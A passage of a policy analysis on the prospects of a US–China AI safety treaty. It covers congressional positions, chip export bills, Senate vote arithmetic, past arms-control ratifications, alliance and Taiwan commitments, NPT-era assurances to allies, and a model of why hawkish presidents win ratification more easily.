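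Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed the most drastic measure. Their bill would ban superintelligence, which they define as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the new department would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence.

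Sanders and Casar would make American companies stop without waiting for China. Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, had objected to this. The two sponsors care more about stopping than about staying ahead. If China joined their ban, neither country would have the banned technology.

| Request | American leadership | Equal duties for China | Equal status for China |
|---|---|---|---|
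| 17 senators' letter | An agreement would protect it | Yes, if both paused | Not requested |
| Meeks, Bera and Jacobs letter | No stated position | Perhaps, through shared standards | Not requested |
| Khanna's letters | Worthless if humans lose control | Yes, with inspections | Not requested |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Less important than a ban | Yes, if China joined the ban | Neither country could hold superintelligence |

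Another House Democrat, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, asked Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules (Gold, 2026, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*). Her request assumes an American in charge. Most other supporters of a safety agreement would accept the same duties for both countries, because an agreement that bound only one side would be useless. But supporters have had no reason to propose giving China a right to frontier AI that Japan and France lacked, and some might well vote against it.

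### The case against concessions

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Trump on the same day as Meeks. He called China America's "foremost foreign adversary and greatest external threat", warned against concessions at the summit, and asked for more effort to keep American AI and chipmaking technology from China, according to The Straits Times' *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026). Much of his letter concerned Taiwan, Iran and detained Americans, and Congress would consider an AI treaty alongside those grievances.

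Moolenaar's House Select Committee on China has treated AI as a contest since at least June 2025, when it held a hearing called *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*. He opened it by announcing "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre. AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* reports that members of both parties introduced the bill that day. In April 2026 the committee held a hearing on China's "campaign to steal America's AI edge". Its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), released in November, warned that China was trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

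A member of Congress could support keeping Chinese models off American computers and still accept China's right to build them, just as the United States can refuse to buy Russian weapons without disputing Russia's right to an army. But the two positions are hard to separate politically, because a senator who has told voters that Chinese models are a trap would not want to explain a vote to call them lawful.

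Republican senators have used similar language. At a Banking Committee hearing in June 2026, Jim Banks of Indiana said that no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China in AI, and the chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, said the country must not let China gain an edge. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) found support in both parties for keeping the American lead. But members of both parties also argued that week that the United States could lose its edge unless it strengthened AI safeguards, according to *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (IANS, 2026).

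### Chip bills and the Nvidia affair

Members of Congress have put more legislative effort into chips than into agreements. A bill from Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, would require location tracking on advanced chips and make exporters report diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. A second Senate bill, from Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch and Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim, aims to keep chipmaking equipment from manufacturers in adversary countries. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), Senate Republicans had agreed to add both Senate bills to the annual defence bill, which was stalled until after the November elections.

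A unanimous committee vote does not guarantee that a bill will become law. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill containing the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia and the White House opposed the act, and negotiators left it out of the final law. Industry groups representing Nvidia, OpenAI and Google have also lobbied against the 2026 bills, though Anthropic has not joined them.

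The 42 votes are also weak evidence of whether Congress would accept an AI agreement. Tracking chips is popular because it requires only some extra engineering from American companies and nothing from voters. It could even help a future agreement, since inspectors enforcing a cap on training would need to know where the chips are.

If Congress wrote the existing chip controls into law, removing them would take another vote, so the president would have less to offer Beijing in return for inspections.

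A scandal at Nvidia in November 2026 gave supporters of tighter controls something new to cite. Chief executive Jensen Huang resigned after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. The board reinstated him on 23 November and said his return posed no national security risk, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

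Three Republican committee chairmen, Moolenaar, Brian Mast and Rick Crawford, announced that Jensen Huang and Nvidia's general counsel would give interviews in early December. The House Select Committee on China's *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026) quotes the chairmen on "a potential breach of our national security" and on how "dangerous" Chinese actors had gained access to advanced chips.

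At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, and that lawmakers would keep investigating.

The affair probably makes the chip bills easier to pass, because Nvidia was one of the main companies resisting them and its chief executive has now conceded that smuggling happens. Its effect on an agreement with China is less clear. Members who think Chinese buyers evade export controls will expect China to evade a treaty too. But smuggling is evidence that chips get past the controls, which weakens the argument for refusing an agreement and waiting for China to fall behind.

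### Neither party is united

Democrats have attacked Trump for much of his second term as too soft on China. Before the Busan meeting in October 2025, Schumer and 11 other senators told Trump that export controls "must not be on the negotiating table", as The Star's *Democrats urge Trump not to ease national security restrictions* (2025) reports. At a news conference on 23 September 2026, the day of the Van Hollen letter, Schumer said Trump was handing China what it needed to win the AI race. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, who signed the letter, also spoke there and asked Congress to set chip policy by law.

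Other senators besides Warren wanted both. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Schumer, Warren and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls* names her, Van Hollen and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico among the senators who asked Trump to restore suspended controls, and all three also signed the letter seeking an AI agreement. The two positions are consistent, and Washington likewise limited technology sales to Moscow throughout the years it negotiated arms treaties. But to Chinese leaders, a proposal for shared rules from people trying to cut off China's chips would look like an offer of permanent second place.

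Some of the Democratic criticism is also about being left out. In *Select Committee Democrats Outline Priorities Ahead of Trump–Xi Meeting in Beijing* (2026), published in May, Democrats on the House Select Committee on China complained that the administration had not consulted Congress or explained what Trump might give up. A president could remove that objection fairly easily by bringing senators into the negotiations early.

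Republican worries about AI have mostly led to proposals for domestic rules. In September 2025, for example, Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal programme to test advanced AI systems for risks such as loss of control. Earlier that year Hawley had introduced a bill to cut American AI off from China almost completely, including in joint research. Nearly every Republican senator also voted to keep state regulation of AI possible in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on it from a budget bill.

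Support for a deal with China is easier to find among conservatives outside Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, called in September for an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement between Trump and Xi. Semafor wrote after the May summit that the argument over AI talks with China "doesn't cut cleanly along partisan lines". The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that Sanders arranged a briefing on AI risks for senators of both parties on 16 September, where the speakers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. But only Democrats signed the two September letters. A treaty would need Republicans who are worried about AI to see a deal with Beijing as part of the remedy, and few have said in public that they do.

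### Counting votes in the new Senate

Democrats won the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 decisively. They will hold 56 Senate seats, including two held by senators who caucus with the party (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*), up from 47 in the outgoing Senate (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*). They will also hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026).

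With all 100 senators present, a treaty needs 67 votes. If *d* Democrats vote against it, the number of Republicans it needs is

67 − (56 − *d*) = 11 + *d*.

If every Democrat votes for the treaty, it needs 11 of the 44 Republicans, or one in four. If ten Democrats refuse, it needs 21 Republicans, or nearly half.

Ten refusals are plausible. Democrats gained nine seats, including Texas, Kansas and South Carolina, and senators from those states will not want to be attacked at the next election for voting for equality with China. In *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, Stevenson reports that Sarah Binder of the Brookings Institution described the new majority as a broad caucus with competing electoral interests. Only 17 of the 47 senators then in the Democratic caucus signed the Van Hollen letter, even though it asked for much less than treaty status.

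An ordinary law, which usually needs 60 votes, would be much easier to pass. It would need four Republicans if the Democrats were united, and 14 if ten Democrats refused. Binder also pointed out that few senators sit in the political centre, so a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might win a dozen or more. If that holds for treaties, the eleventh Republican may be only slightly harder to win than the fourth. Democrats would have to give up some terms to win these votes, and equal standing for China would be an obvious one for Republicans to ask them to drop.

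The number of votes a treaty needs also falls when senators are absent. With 90 present, 60 votes would be enough. Republicans who privately favoured a treaty could therefore help it by missing the vote, though ten such absences would be hard to explain.

### Three treaty votes

The Senate has agreed to equal terms with a rival fairly recently. In December 2010 it approved New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and gave them equal rights to inspect each other's bases. The vote was 71 to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour.

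Parity was hardly an issue in that debate, since the two arsenals had been roughly equal for decades. The objections concerned American missile defences, Russian cheating and the state of American nuclear laboratories. President Obama answered the last objection by promising about $85 billion over ten years to modernize the nuclear weapons complex. A president seeking votes for an AI treaty might similarly have to promise large sums for chip factories or military AI, which Beijing would dislike.

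Timing mattered too. The Senate voted three days before Christmas, when Democrats still had 58 seats and needed nine Republicans to reach the required 67 votes. In January they fell to 53 seats and would have needed 14 Republicans.

The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999 by 48 votes to 51, with only four Republicans voting for it. The treaty would have put every member, including China, under the same ban. Republican opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might one day need to test its own ageing weapons. Both objections would be stronger against an AI treaty. A hidden training run produces no seismic waves, and American companies would want to keep building larger models, whereas the United States had already stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992.

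The Senate's 2012 vote on the United Nations disability convention is perhaps the most discouraging case. The convention drew heavily on the Americans with Disabilities Act and would have required little change in the United States. Bob Dole, a former Republican leader of the Senate, came to the chamber in a wheelchair to support it. The vote was 61 to 38, five votes short of the two-thirds needed. Opponents said that a United Nations committee might interfere with American parents who taught their children at home, though the committee could only make recommendations. Senators who objected to such a committee are unlikely to accept foreign inspectors with a right to enter American data centres.

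The table shows how the new Senate would vote if all 56 Democrats voted yes and its 44 Republicans voted yes at the same rate as Republicans did on each treaty.

| Treaty | Vote | Republicans in favour | Same share of 44 | Total in the new Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty, 1999 | 48–51 | 4 of 54 | 3 | 59 |
| New START, 2010 | 71–26 | 13 of 42 | 14 | 70 |
| Disability convention, 2012 | 61–38 | 8 of 47 | 7 | 63 |

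On these figures, an AI treaty would pass only if it did as well with Republicans as New START did, and even then four Democratic defections would defeat it. Of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START in 2010, only Lisa Murkowski of Alaska will still be in the Senate in January.

But all three presidents were Democrats facing Republican opponents, and a treaty that reaches the Senate before 2029 would come from Trump. Republican presidents have had a far easier time with arms control. The Senate approved Reagan's treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, George H. W. Bush's first START treaty by 93 to 6 in 1992, and George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty by 95 to 0 in 2003. Republican senators were readier to trust an agreement from a president of their own party, and most Democrats already favored arms control.

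The same could happen with AI. If Trump told his party that a deal with Xi protected American workers and kept America ahead, he would need only 11 Republicans, and might find it harder to keep the votes of Democrats who have accused him for a year of giving too much away. But Trump opposes global AI rules, and he would have to want the treaty. A Democratic president elected in 2028 would be more likely to want one but less able to win Republican votes for it.

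### How senators could stop or reshape a treaty

A treaty goes first to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose chair decides when to hold hearings and whether to hold a vote. Opponents who control the schedule can stop a treaty by delaying the vote or by rushing it. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman in the late 1990s, kept the test-ban treaty in committee for two years while he demanded action on other agreements. Then the Republican leader, Trent Lott, offered a vote at about two weeks' notice, knowing that the treaty would lose. Clinton asked for a postponement and 62 senators signed a letter supporting one, but a few opponents insisted on going ahead, and the Senate rejected the treaty.

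Chris Coons of Delaware is due to become chairman in January. He would probably give an AI agreement a hearing, but his record suggests he would question it hard. After the Busan meeting, he and Senator Michael Bennet complained that Trump's "repeated concessions" had left Xi emboldened (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, *Bennet, Coons Statement on President Trump's Concessions to President Xi*, 2025). Before a later summit, he joined Ricketts and 14 other senators in a resolution calling for stronger military deterrence of China. He has also warned against giving "away the store" in return for "fig leaves" (NOTUS, *Bipartisan Senators Push Tough China Stance Before Trump-Xi Summit*).

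Coons also signed the *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats Statement on Trump-Xi Summit*, which criticized the results of the Beijing summit but called it important to maintain dialogue with China. Two of the other signers, Van Hollen and Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, later signed the letter seeking an AI agreement. An agreement with real inspections could win support on the Foreign Relations Committee, but Coons would see one that mainly acknowledged China's right to frontier AI as a major concession with very little in return.

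If the committee approves a treaty, it sends the full Senate a resolution of consent, and senators can then change the treaty's terms. The final vote needs two thirds, but senators can add conditions by a simple majority. Opponents can therefore help pass a condition that the other country will never accept and then vote against the treaty anyway. In 2010 Senator John McCain tried to remove a line in New START's preamble about the link between offensive missiles and missile defences. Any change to the text would have sent the treaty back to Moscow, and the Senate rejected his amendment by 59 votes to 37.

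Senators more often attach conditions to their consent than amend a treaty's text. A reservation changes what the United States agrees to do, an understanding states how it interprets a clause, and other conditions set requirements for the president to meet before or after joining. In 1997, Helms's committee sent the Chemical Weapons Convention to the floor with 33 conditions. The Senate removed five, including one that would have kept the United States out until Russia had joined, and approved the treaty with the other 28.

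Several additions of this kind could take away China's equal standing while leaving most of an AI treaty in place:

| Possible addition | Effect on equal standing |
|---|---|
| An understanding that the treaty does not accept China as America's equal | Same duties, but Washington denies the recognition |
| A reservation exempting American military and intelligence models | China would demand the same exemption, so the limits would be equal but weak |
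| A reservation refusing Chinese inspectors | China would refuse American ones, and verification would fail |
| A condition that the president certify China's compliance every year or withdraw | China's standing would depend on a yearly American judgement |
| A condition that all chip controls stay in force | Equal rights on paper, unequal means of using them |

The understanding would be the easiest to add and the most tempting, because a senator could vote for the treaty and still tell voters that it conceded nothing. American officials issued a similar denial about India's nuclear status in 2005, but India got civilian nuclear trade in return. China would get nothing comparable if the United States also kept its chip controls.

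China could respond to a reservation by claiming the same exception, and a two-party treaty could not take effect until China had accepted any reservation. The yearly certification is more dangerous to China because it would impose no matching test on the United States and would give every new Congress a chance to argue that China had failed. If supporters had 67 firm votes, they could defeat all of these additions. More likely, the last few senators needed to reach 67 would demand one of the additions in return for their votes.

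## What US commitments to allies allow

US commitments to allies would not stop a president from recognizing China as a frontier AI power or giving it equal rights in a two-party agreement. None of the defence treaties covers the subject, and the law on Taiwan would matter only if Taiwan were part of the deal. The fourth premise of the case against treaty status, that commitments to allies forbid it, is therefore legally wrong. It is stronger as a political point, because a nonproliferation-style agreement needs the allies' signatures, and they would want a great deal in return for giving up frontier AI while China kept it.

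### The defence treaties

Under the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, an armed attack on one NATO member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all, though each member decides how to respond. The US treaties with the Philippines and Australia (both 1951), South Korea (1953) and Japan (1960) are looser. Each country accepts that an attack on the other would endanger it too, and agrees to act according to its own constitutional processes.

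Recognizing a Chinese right to train large models would breach none of these treaties, because training a model is not an armed attack. NATO members also promise not to make agreements that conflict with their treaty, but the United States signed SALT I and SALT II with the Soviet Union, the country NATO existed to deter, and the alliance continued.

The treaties also commit the parties to build up their capacity to resist attack, through self-help and mutual aid. If frontier AI becomes as useful to armies as many officials expect, asking Japan to forgo it would be hard to reconcile with that clause, though the United States asked Japan and West Germany to forgo nuclear weapons under very similar clauses. All five treaties provide for consultation in some form, so an ally that felt exposed could insist on being heard, but it could not veto an American agreement with China.

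### The Taiwan Relations Act and the Six Assurances

Taiwan has had no defence treaty with the United States since President Carter ended the old one. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979 to fill part of the gap. The act requires the United States to make available the arms Taiwan needs to defend itself, but not to fight for Taiwan. The president and Congress must decide what to supply based solely on their judgement of Taiwan's defence needs. The act also makes it US policy to keep the capacity to resist force or coercion against the island.

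Recognizing China as an equal in AI would not change these commitments. But if Beijing asked Washington to withhold weapons from Taiwan as part of the deal, a president who agreed would be considering something other than Taiwan's needs, contrary to the Taiwan Relations Act. Congress would probably have to enforce the act, as with the 1961 arms control law. Opponents of a strict cap on AI training could also argue that it would weaken the American forces that the act is meant to keep strong.

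The Six Assurances have a weaker legal basis. Ronald Reagan gave them to Taipei in 1982, while agreeing with Beijing to gradually reduce arms sales to Taiwan. He assured Taipei that the United States had not agreed to set a date for ending the sales, to consult Beijing about them, or to revise the Taiwan Relations Act. The United States would not mediate or press Taipei to negotiate, and it had not changed its position on who has sovereignty over Taiwan. A law Trump signed in 2018 made it American policy to honour commitments to Taiwan consistent with the assurances, but gave nobody a practical way to enforce them.

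Trump has already tested one of these commitments. When asked about arms for Taiwan shortly before he left for Beijing in May 2026, he said, "I'm going to have that discussion with President Xi" (Good Morning America, 2026). His defenders could say that Reagan was only describing what the United States had agreed to in 1982. Even so, a discussion with Xi is very close to the consultation that Taipei thought the United States had promised to avoid, and no law prevented it.

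### AI and chip arrangements

The newer arrangements on AI give allies fewer rights than their names suggest. In July 2025 Trump created the American AI Exports Program to promote the package exports proposed in his AI Action Plan. The White House's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* aims to strengthen relations with allies and reduce "international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". American companies had from 1 April to 30 June 2026 to form consortia and submit proposals, according to the Department of Commerce (2026).

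The programme's direct benefits go to the sellers. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, a law firm's summary, lists faster reviews of export licences and priority for federal credit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) specifies that the packages must still comply with export controls. Japan can therefore buy a package if Washington licenses it, but has no right to one. The programme could continue under an agreement that let China supply other countries too, though there would be less reason for it.

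Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on the supply chains behind AI, started in December 2025 with seven signatories, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain. By August 2026 it had 25, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI and encouraging its development, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says the EU joined in June. Taiwan attended the first meeting only as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*.

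Recognizing China as an equal would not breach the Pax Silica declaration, which is a framework for cooperation, but it would undercut the declaration's purpose. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes a coalition of trusted partners formed to compete with China. The Pax Silica AI declaration would be more awkward. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes its signatories as committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. After collecting those commitments in June 2026, American diplomats would have to ask many of the same governments to stop training frontier models.

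The United States made technology deals with Britain and Japan in the autumn of 2025. Both are non-binding memoranda on research, standards and investment, and neither obliges the United States to supply an AI model or to deny China equal status. Within three months, the United States had suspended work on the British deal because of a trade dispute.

| Commitment | Effect of agreed equality with China | Effect of a treaty under which allies forgo frontier AI |
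|---|---|---|
| Defence treaties | None in law | No breach, but strains the duty to build up defences |
| Taiwan Relations Act | None, unless arms sales enter the deal | The same, plus the problem of Taiwan's chip factories |
| Six Assurances | None, unless Taiwan enters the talks | Pressure on Taipei to accept terms could break one |
| AI exports programme | Little | Weakens its aim of displacing Chinese suppliers |
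| Pax Silica | Weakens its purpose | Contradicts its statement on AI development |
| Deals with Britain and Japan | Little | Leaves little point to joint work on frontier models |

### Dependence on a patron that has settled with the rival

Japan already depends on American troops and, to a large extent, on American models. A nonproliferation-style agreement would keep it from having frontier laboratories of its own, leaving it no alternative if Washington later raised prices, kept its best models at home, or threatened to cut off access during a trade dispute. Japan would also have to rely on a president with a new reason to avoid quarrels with Beijing, since a quarrel might end the inspections the AI agreement depended on.

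Japanese officials have had a similar concern about any American admission of nuclear vulnerability to China. The September summit did not reassure them. Roy (2026), in *Trump-Xi summit leaves Japan and South Korea feeling like bargaining chips*, wrote that Japan and South Korea were nervous in their dealings with Trump, while he met Xi at the airport and called him a "good friend". Both allies had hoped the talks would bring more American support for their security and economic interests. Roy was writing about the relationship in general. An agreement that also ranked Japan below China in a major technology would presumably alarm Tokyo more than Trump's welcome of Xi did.

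There are reasons to think the US-Japan alliance would survive if Washington recognized China as an equal in frontier AI. Washington had a similar stake in its arms agreements with Moscow, and West Germany remained an ally throughout. Japan is also not close to the frontier in AI, so it would be giving up an option it has hardly used. Japan's prime minister learned of Nixon's planned visit to Beijing only minutes before Nixon announced it in July 1971. The alliance held, but Japan hurried to reach its own settlement with Beijing, recognizing it in 1972, more than six years before the United States did. An ally that loses confidence in Washington may keep its treaty and still move closer to China.

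### Taiwan's chip industry

The other main worry is that Taiwan's chip factories would become a subject of negotiation. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Inspectors enforcing a cap on training could count those chips most easily as they leave the factory. China would also ask for an end to the chip controls, and TSMC is the supplier it would most want back.

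Taiwan's chip industry has been part of American policy towards China for years. Washington decides much of what TSMC may sell there, because TSMC's factories use American equipment and software. These controls restrict China, but an agreement with Beijing might give it influence over how Taiwan's main industry is run.

Taiwan could not easily represent itself in an agreement, because Beijing would object to its joining any treaty as a state. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for working around this. After the International Atomic Energy Agency expelled Taipei in 1971, its inspectors kept visiting Taiwan under an agreement among the agency, Taipei and Washington. The United States also made Taiwan shut down a research reactor in 1988, when it suspected a weapons programme. A similar arrangement could bring neutral inspectors into chip factories without settling Taiwan's status. But Washington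 and Beijing would still have written the rules, and Taipei would have accepted them under pressure, which is close to what the Six Assurances were meant to rule out.

Before the Beijing summit, Shaheen, Tillis and other members of Congress warned in *Bipartisan Letter to President Trump on Taiwan* (2026) that the United States would lose a "vital democratic and technology partner" if China took control of the island. They also warned that allies would then have to adjust to a regional order dominated by Beijing.

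### How Washington raised allies' interests in 2026

Most of the pressure on Trump that spring concerned a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, which Congress had informally approved but the administration had not formally submitted. In a letter to Trump, Jeanne Shaheen, five other Democratic senators and two Republican senators said he could press China on trade while making clear that American support for Taiwan was "not up for negotiation". On the day the Beijing talks began, Senator Elissa Slotkin's office published another bipartisan appeal in *Slotkin, Bennet and Curtis Urge Secretary Rubio to Reaffirm U.S. Commitments* (2026). It opposed any unilateral change to policy or new declaration on Taiwan. The signers argued that the US commitment to Taiwan supports the credibility of American promises to allies "in the region and beyond", according to MEAWW's *Bipartisan senators press Rubio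 to hold firm on Taiwan before Trump-Xi summit*.

Congress could embarrass Trump over Taiwan but could not force him to act. After the Beijing summit, Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee objected that he had consulted Xi about American obligations to Taiwan. The administration replied that its policy had not changed, according to Domino Theory's *Congress Pushes Back After Beijing Summit*. ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted that the administration was still delaying the arms package for Taiwan a week before Xi came to Washington. *US allies fret their position could be weakened in China talks* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that analysts expected Xi to ask Trump to halt the package.

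Administration officials preferred to reassure allies shortly before each meeting with Xi. Three days before the September summit, the United States restated its commitment to defend Japan and South Korea, and all three countries expressed support for Taiwan, according to CNA's *US stresses backing for Japan, Korea and Taiwan ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Secretary of State Marco Rubio met his counterparts from India, Japan and Australia, the other members of the Quad. He denied that the group was an "anti-China" coalition but acknowledged that its concerns kept involving one country, according to The Korea Times' *Quad not 'anti-China', says Rubio* (2026). Trump then met regional allies in Manila on his way to see Xi.

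These reassurances were about defence and coercion. The 17 senators who asked for an agreement with Xi in September came closest to linking allies with AI. They wrote that AI safety would need cooperation with "many countries", but that it "must start with" China, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. That order makes sense if the two leading powers are the main source of danger. It also means that Japan and Britain would see the terms only after Washington and Beijing had settled them, much as West Germany did with the NPT.

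### The 1967 interpretations

In the early 1960s the United States proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that NATO members would own and crew together. The Soviet Union would not accept any non-proliferation treaty that permitted it, mainly because it would have given West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. American and Soviet negotiators drafted the treaty's first two articles in about a week in September 1966. According to Alberque (2017), a history based on American and NATO records, the Americans gave up the Multilateral Force, and in exchange the Soviets dropped language against allied "participation" in nuclear arrangements, training, and the stationing of weapons on allied soil.

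NATO's council received the text two weeks later. An American document in the National Security Archive, a research library in Washington, rates the record of consulting West Germany as good only "until the fall of 1966". The West Germans wanted to know exactly what Moscow had accepted. In January 1967 William Foster, the chief American negotiator, went to Bonn and answered twelve questions. His officials cut the list to four, discussed the answers with NATO in early April, and completed them on 28 April 1967:

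- The treaty bans the transfer of nuclear bombs and warheads, or control over them, but does not cover missiles and aircraft without warheads.
- It does not cover consultation and planning on nuclear defence among allies.
- It does not cover American weapons stationed in allied countries, as long as the United States keeps control of them. If the allies decided to go to war, the treaty would no longer apply.
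- It would not stop a federated European state from inheriting the nuclear status of Britain or France.

All four answers rest on the principle that the treaty "deals only with what is prohibited" and so permits everything else. That reading preserved nuclear sharing, under which American bombs stayed in Europe and allied crews trained to deliver them in wartime.

Washington wanted Moscow to stay silent on the interpretations and did not ask it to endorse them. A March 1967 American briefing paper, also in the National Security Archive, conceded that officials could "never be sure" how Moscow would interpret the treaty and could not expect it to approve NATO's arrangements publicly. Foster handed the four answers to his Soviet counterpart, who made no comment, and Soviet delegates did not raise the subject again in the negotiations. The administration put the answers before the Senate in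 July 1968. A British minister gave Parliament the same reading of the two articles that month and reaffirmed Britain's commitment to NATO, according to Hansard (1968).

The answers removed an objection but did not make the treaty popular. According to *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, an American paper from April 1967 (National Security Archive), the Germans saw little benefit in it for themselves but expected "tremendous" pressure to sign. The governing coalition was so divided that it put off the decision until after the 1969 election, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*. West Germany signed that November and ratified in 1975. Washington was less accommodating to allies with further questions. When Australia wanted more interpretations, on inspections, American officials warned that raising them could upset a delicate compromise,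 according to *Cablegram from Shaw to Department of External Affairs*.

Moscow muted its criticism of nuclear sharing but continued to believe that it violated the spirit of the treaty, according to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), a Russian account. Hood (2026) treats the legality of sharing as still open to dispute, and covers Russia's arrangement with Belarus as well as NATO's. China is now among the critics. Pacific Forum (2025) disputes a Chinese report that challenged NATO's arrangements, arguing that the negotiating record supports the American reading of the treaty.

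### What a similar assurance would offer in AI

An AI treaty would probably ban holders of frontier models from handing over the weights, the files that contain what a model learned in training. American officials could tell allies in writing that the treaty did not cover using those models over a network, running them in guarded data centres on allied soil, or planning together how armed forces would use them.

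| 1967 answer | AI equivalent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allies may have missiles without warheads | Allies may have chips without frontier models | The same chips can train a model |
| Allies may join nuclear planning | Allies help decide how American models are used | Private companies make many of those decisions |
| US bombs may stay on allied soil | US models may run on allied soil | Users can distil them |
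| A European state could inherit nuclear status | The EU could inherit a member's holder status | Useless if no member is a holder |

A German company with unlimited access to an American model could distil it, training a rival model on its outputs. Nuclear sharing carries no such risk, because a German pilot can train with an American bomb for years without getting any closer to building one. Washington would therefore have to limit and monitor how allies used American models, and the limits would make the promise of access less valuable to them.

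A promise of computing power would be expensive in a way that nuclear protection was not, because allies would use it every day. On Epoch AI's figures, the United States has roughly 72 percent of a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, or 14.4 million. Setting aside 5 percent for allies would take 720,000. If each rented for two dollars an hour, the bill would be

720,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $12.6 billion a year.

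The sum is affordable, but private companies own most of the chips and have their own customers. Congress would have to pay for the capacity or pass a law reserving it. If the promise came only from the executive branch, Washington could suspend it, as it did the deal with Britain.

If the treaty allowed the United States to run frontier models in Japan, it would also allow China to run them in Russia or Iran. The Soviet Union made little use of the equivalent freedom for nuclear weapons in 1967, since it never gave its allies access to them, but Russia later cited NATO's practice to defend deploying nuclear weapons in Belarus. American officials would have to decide whether to accept a Chinese data centre in Iran to keep Japan content.

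Beijing might not stay silent either. Moscow had a strong reason to stay silent, because it had just obtained the end of the Multilateral Force. The closest AI equivalent to that force would be a frontier laboratory that the United States, Britain and Japan owned jointly. China might well accept broad allied access in return for a ban on such a laboratory, but Washington would then give up the arrangement that allies would probably like best, since joint owners cannot be cut off as easily as customers.

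The allies would also have more bargaining power than West Germany had. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the specialized memory that AI chips need. A president could sign a bilateral agreement with Xi over these countries' objections. But if the Netherlands and South Korea refused to join a nonproliferation-style agreement, they could supply the next country that wanted to build frontier AI. The United States would then have recognized China as an equal without getting other countries to abstain from building frontier AI, which was the purpose of the recognition.

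## Presidents, voters and AI companies

Most American voters want companies to develop AI more cautiously, and they would probably not punish a president for making a safety agreement with China. It is much less clear whether they would accept China as an equal, because pollsters have rarely asked. There is therefore little direct evidence for the fifth premise of the case against treaty status, that voters would punish it, though a well-funded campaign against a treaty could make it true. Much would also depend on which president signed. According to an old saying in American politics, only a president with a hawkish record can make peace with an enemy, as the anti-communist Richard Nixon did when he went to Beijing in 1972.

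### Whether it takes a hawk

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, tested the saying on arms control treaties. They concluded that doves can make such deals too, but need to offer larger concessions at home than hawks do to get them ratified.

Their argument starts from a model in which each politician weighs military strength against everything else the country could spend its money on:

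U = (1 − m) + g × m ÷ (m + r)

Here m is the share of American resources that goes to the military, r is the rival's share, and g measures how much the politician cares about prevailing over the rival. Hawks have a high g. Suppose both countries spend 0.2 and a treaty would cut both to 0.1. For a hawk with g = 1 and a dove with g = 0.5, the model gives these values:

| | No treaty | Both countries cut | Only the United States cuts |
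|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.23 |
| Dove | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.07 |

Hawkish and dovish presidents both prefer a treaty the rival keeps to no treaty. Only the dove would also prefer a treaty the rival breaks to no treaty, because the dove wants to spend less anyway. Senators usually know less about the rival than the president does, so for them a hawk's signature is much better evidence than a dove's that the treaty is safe.

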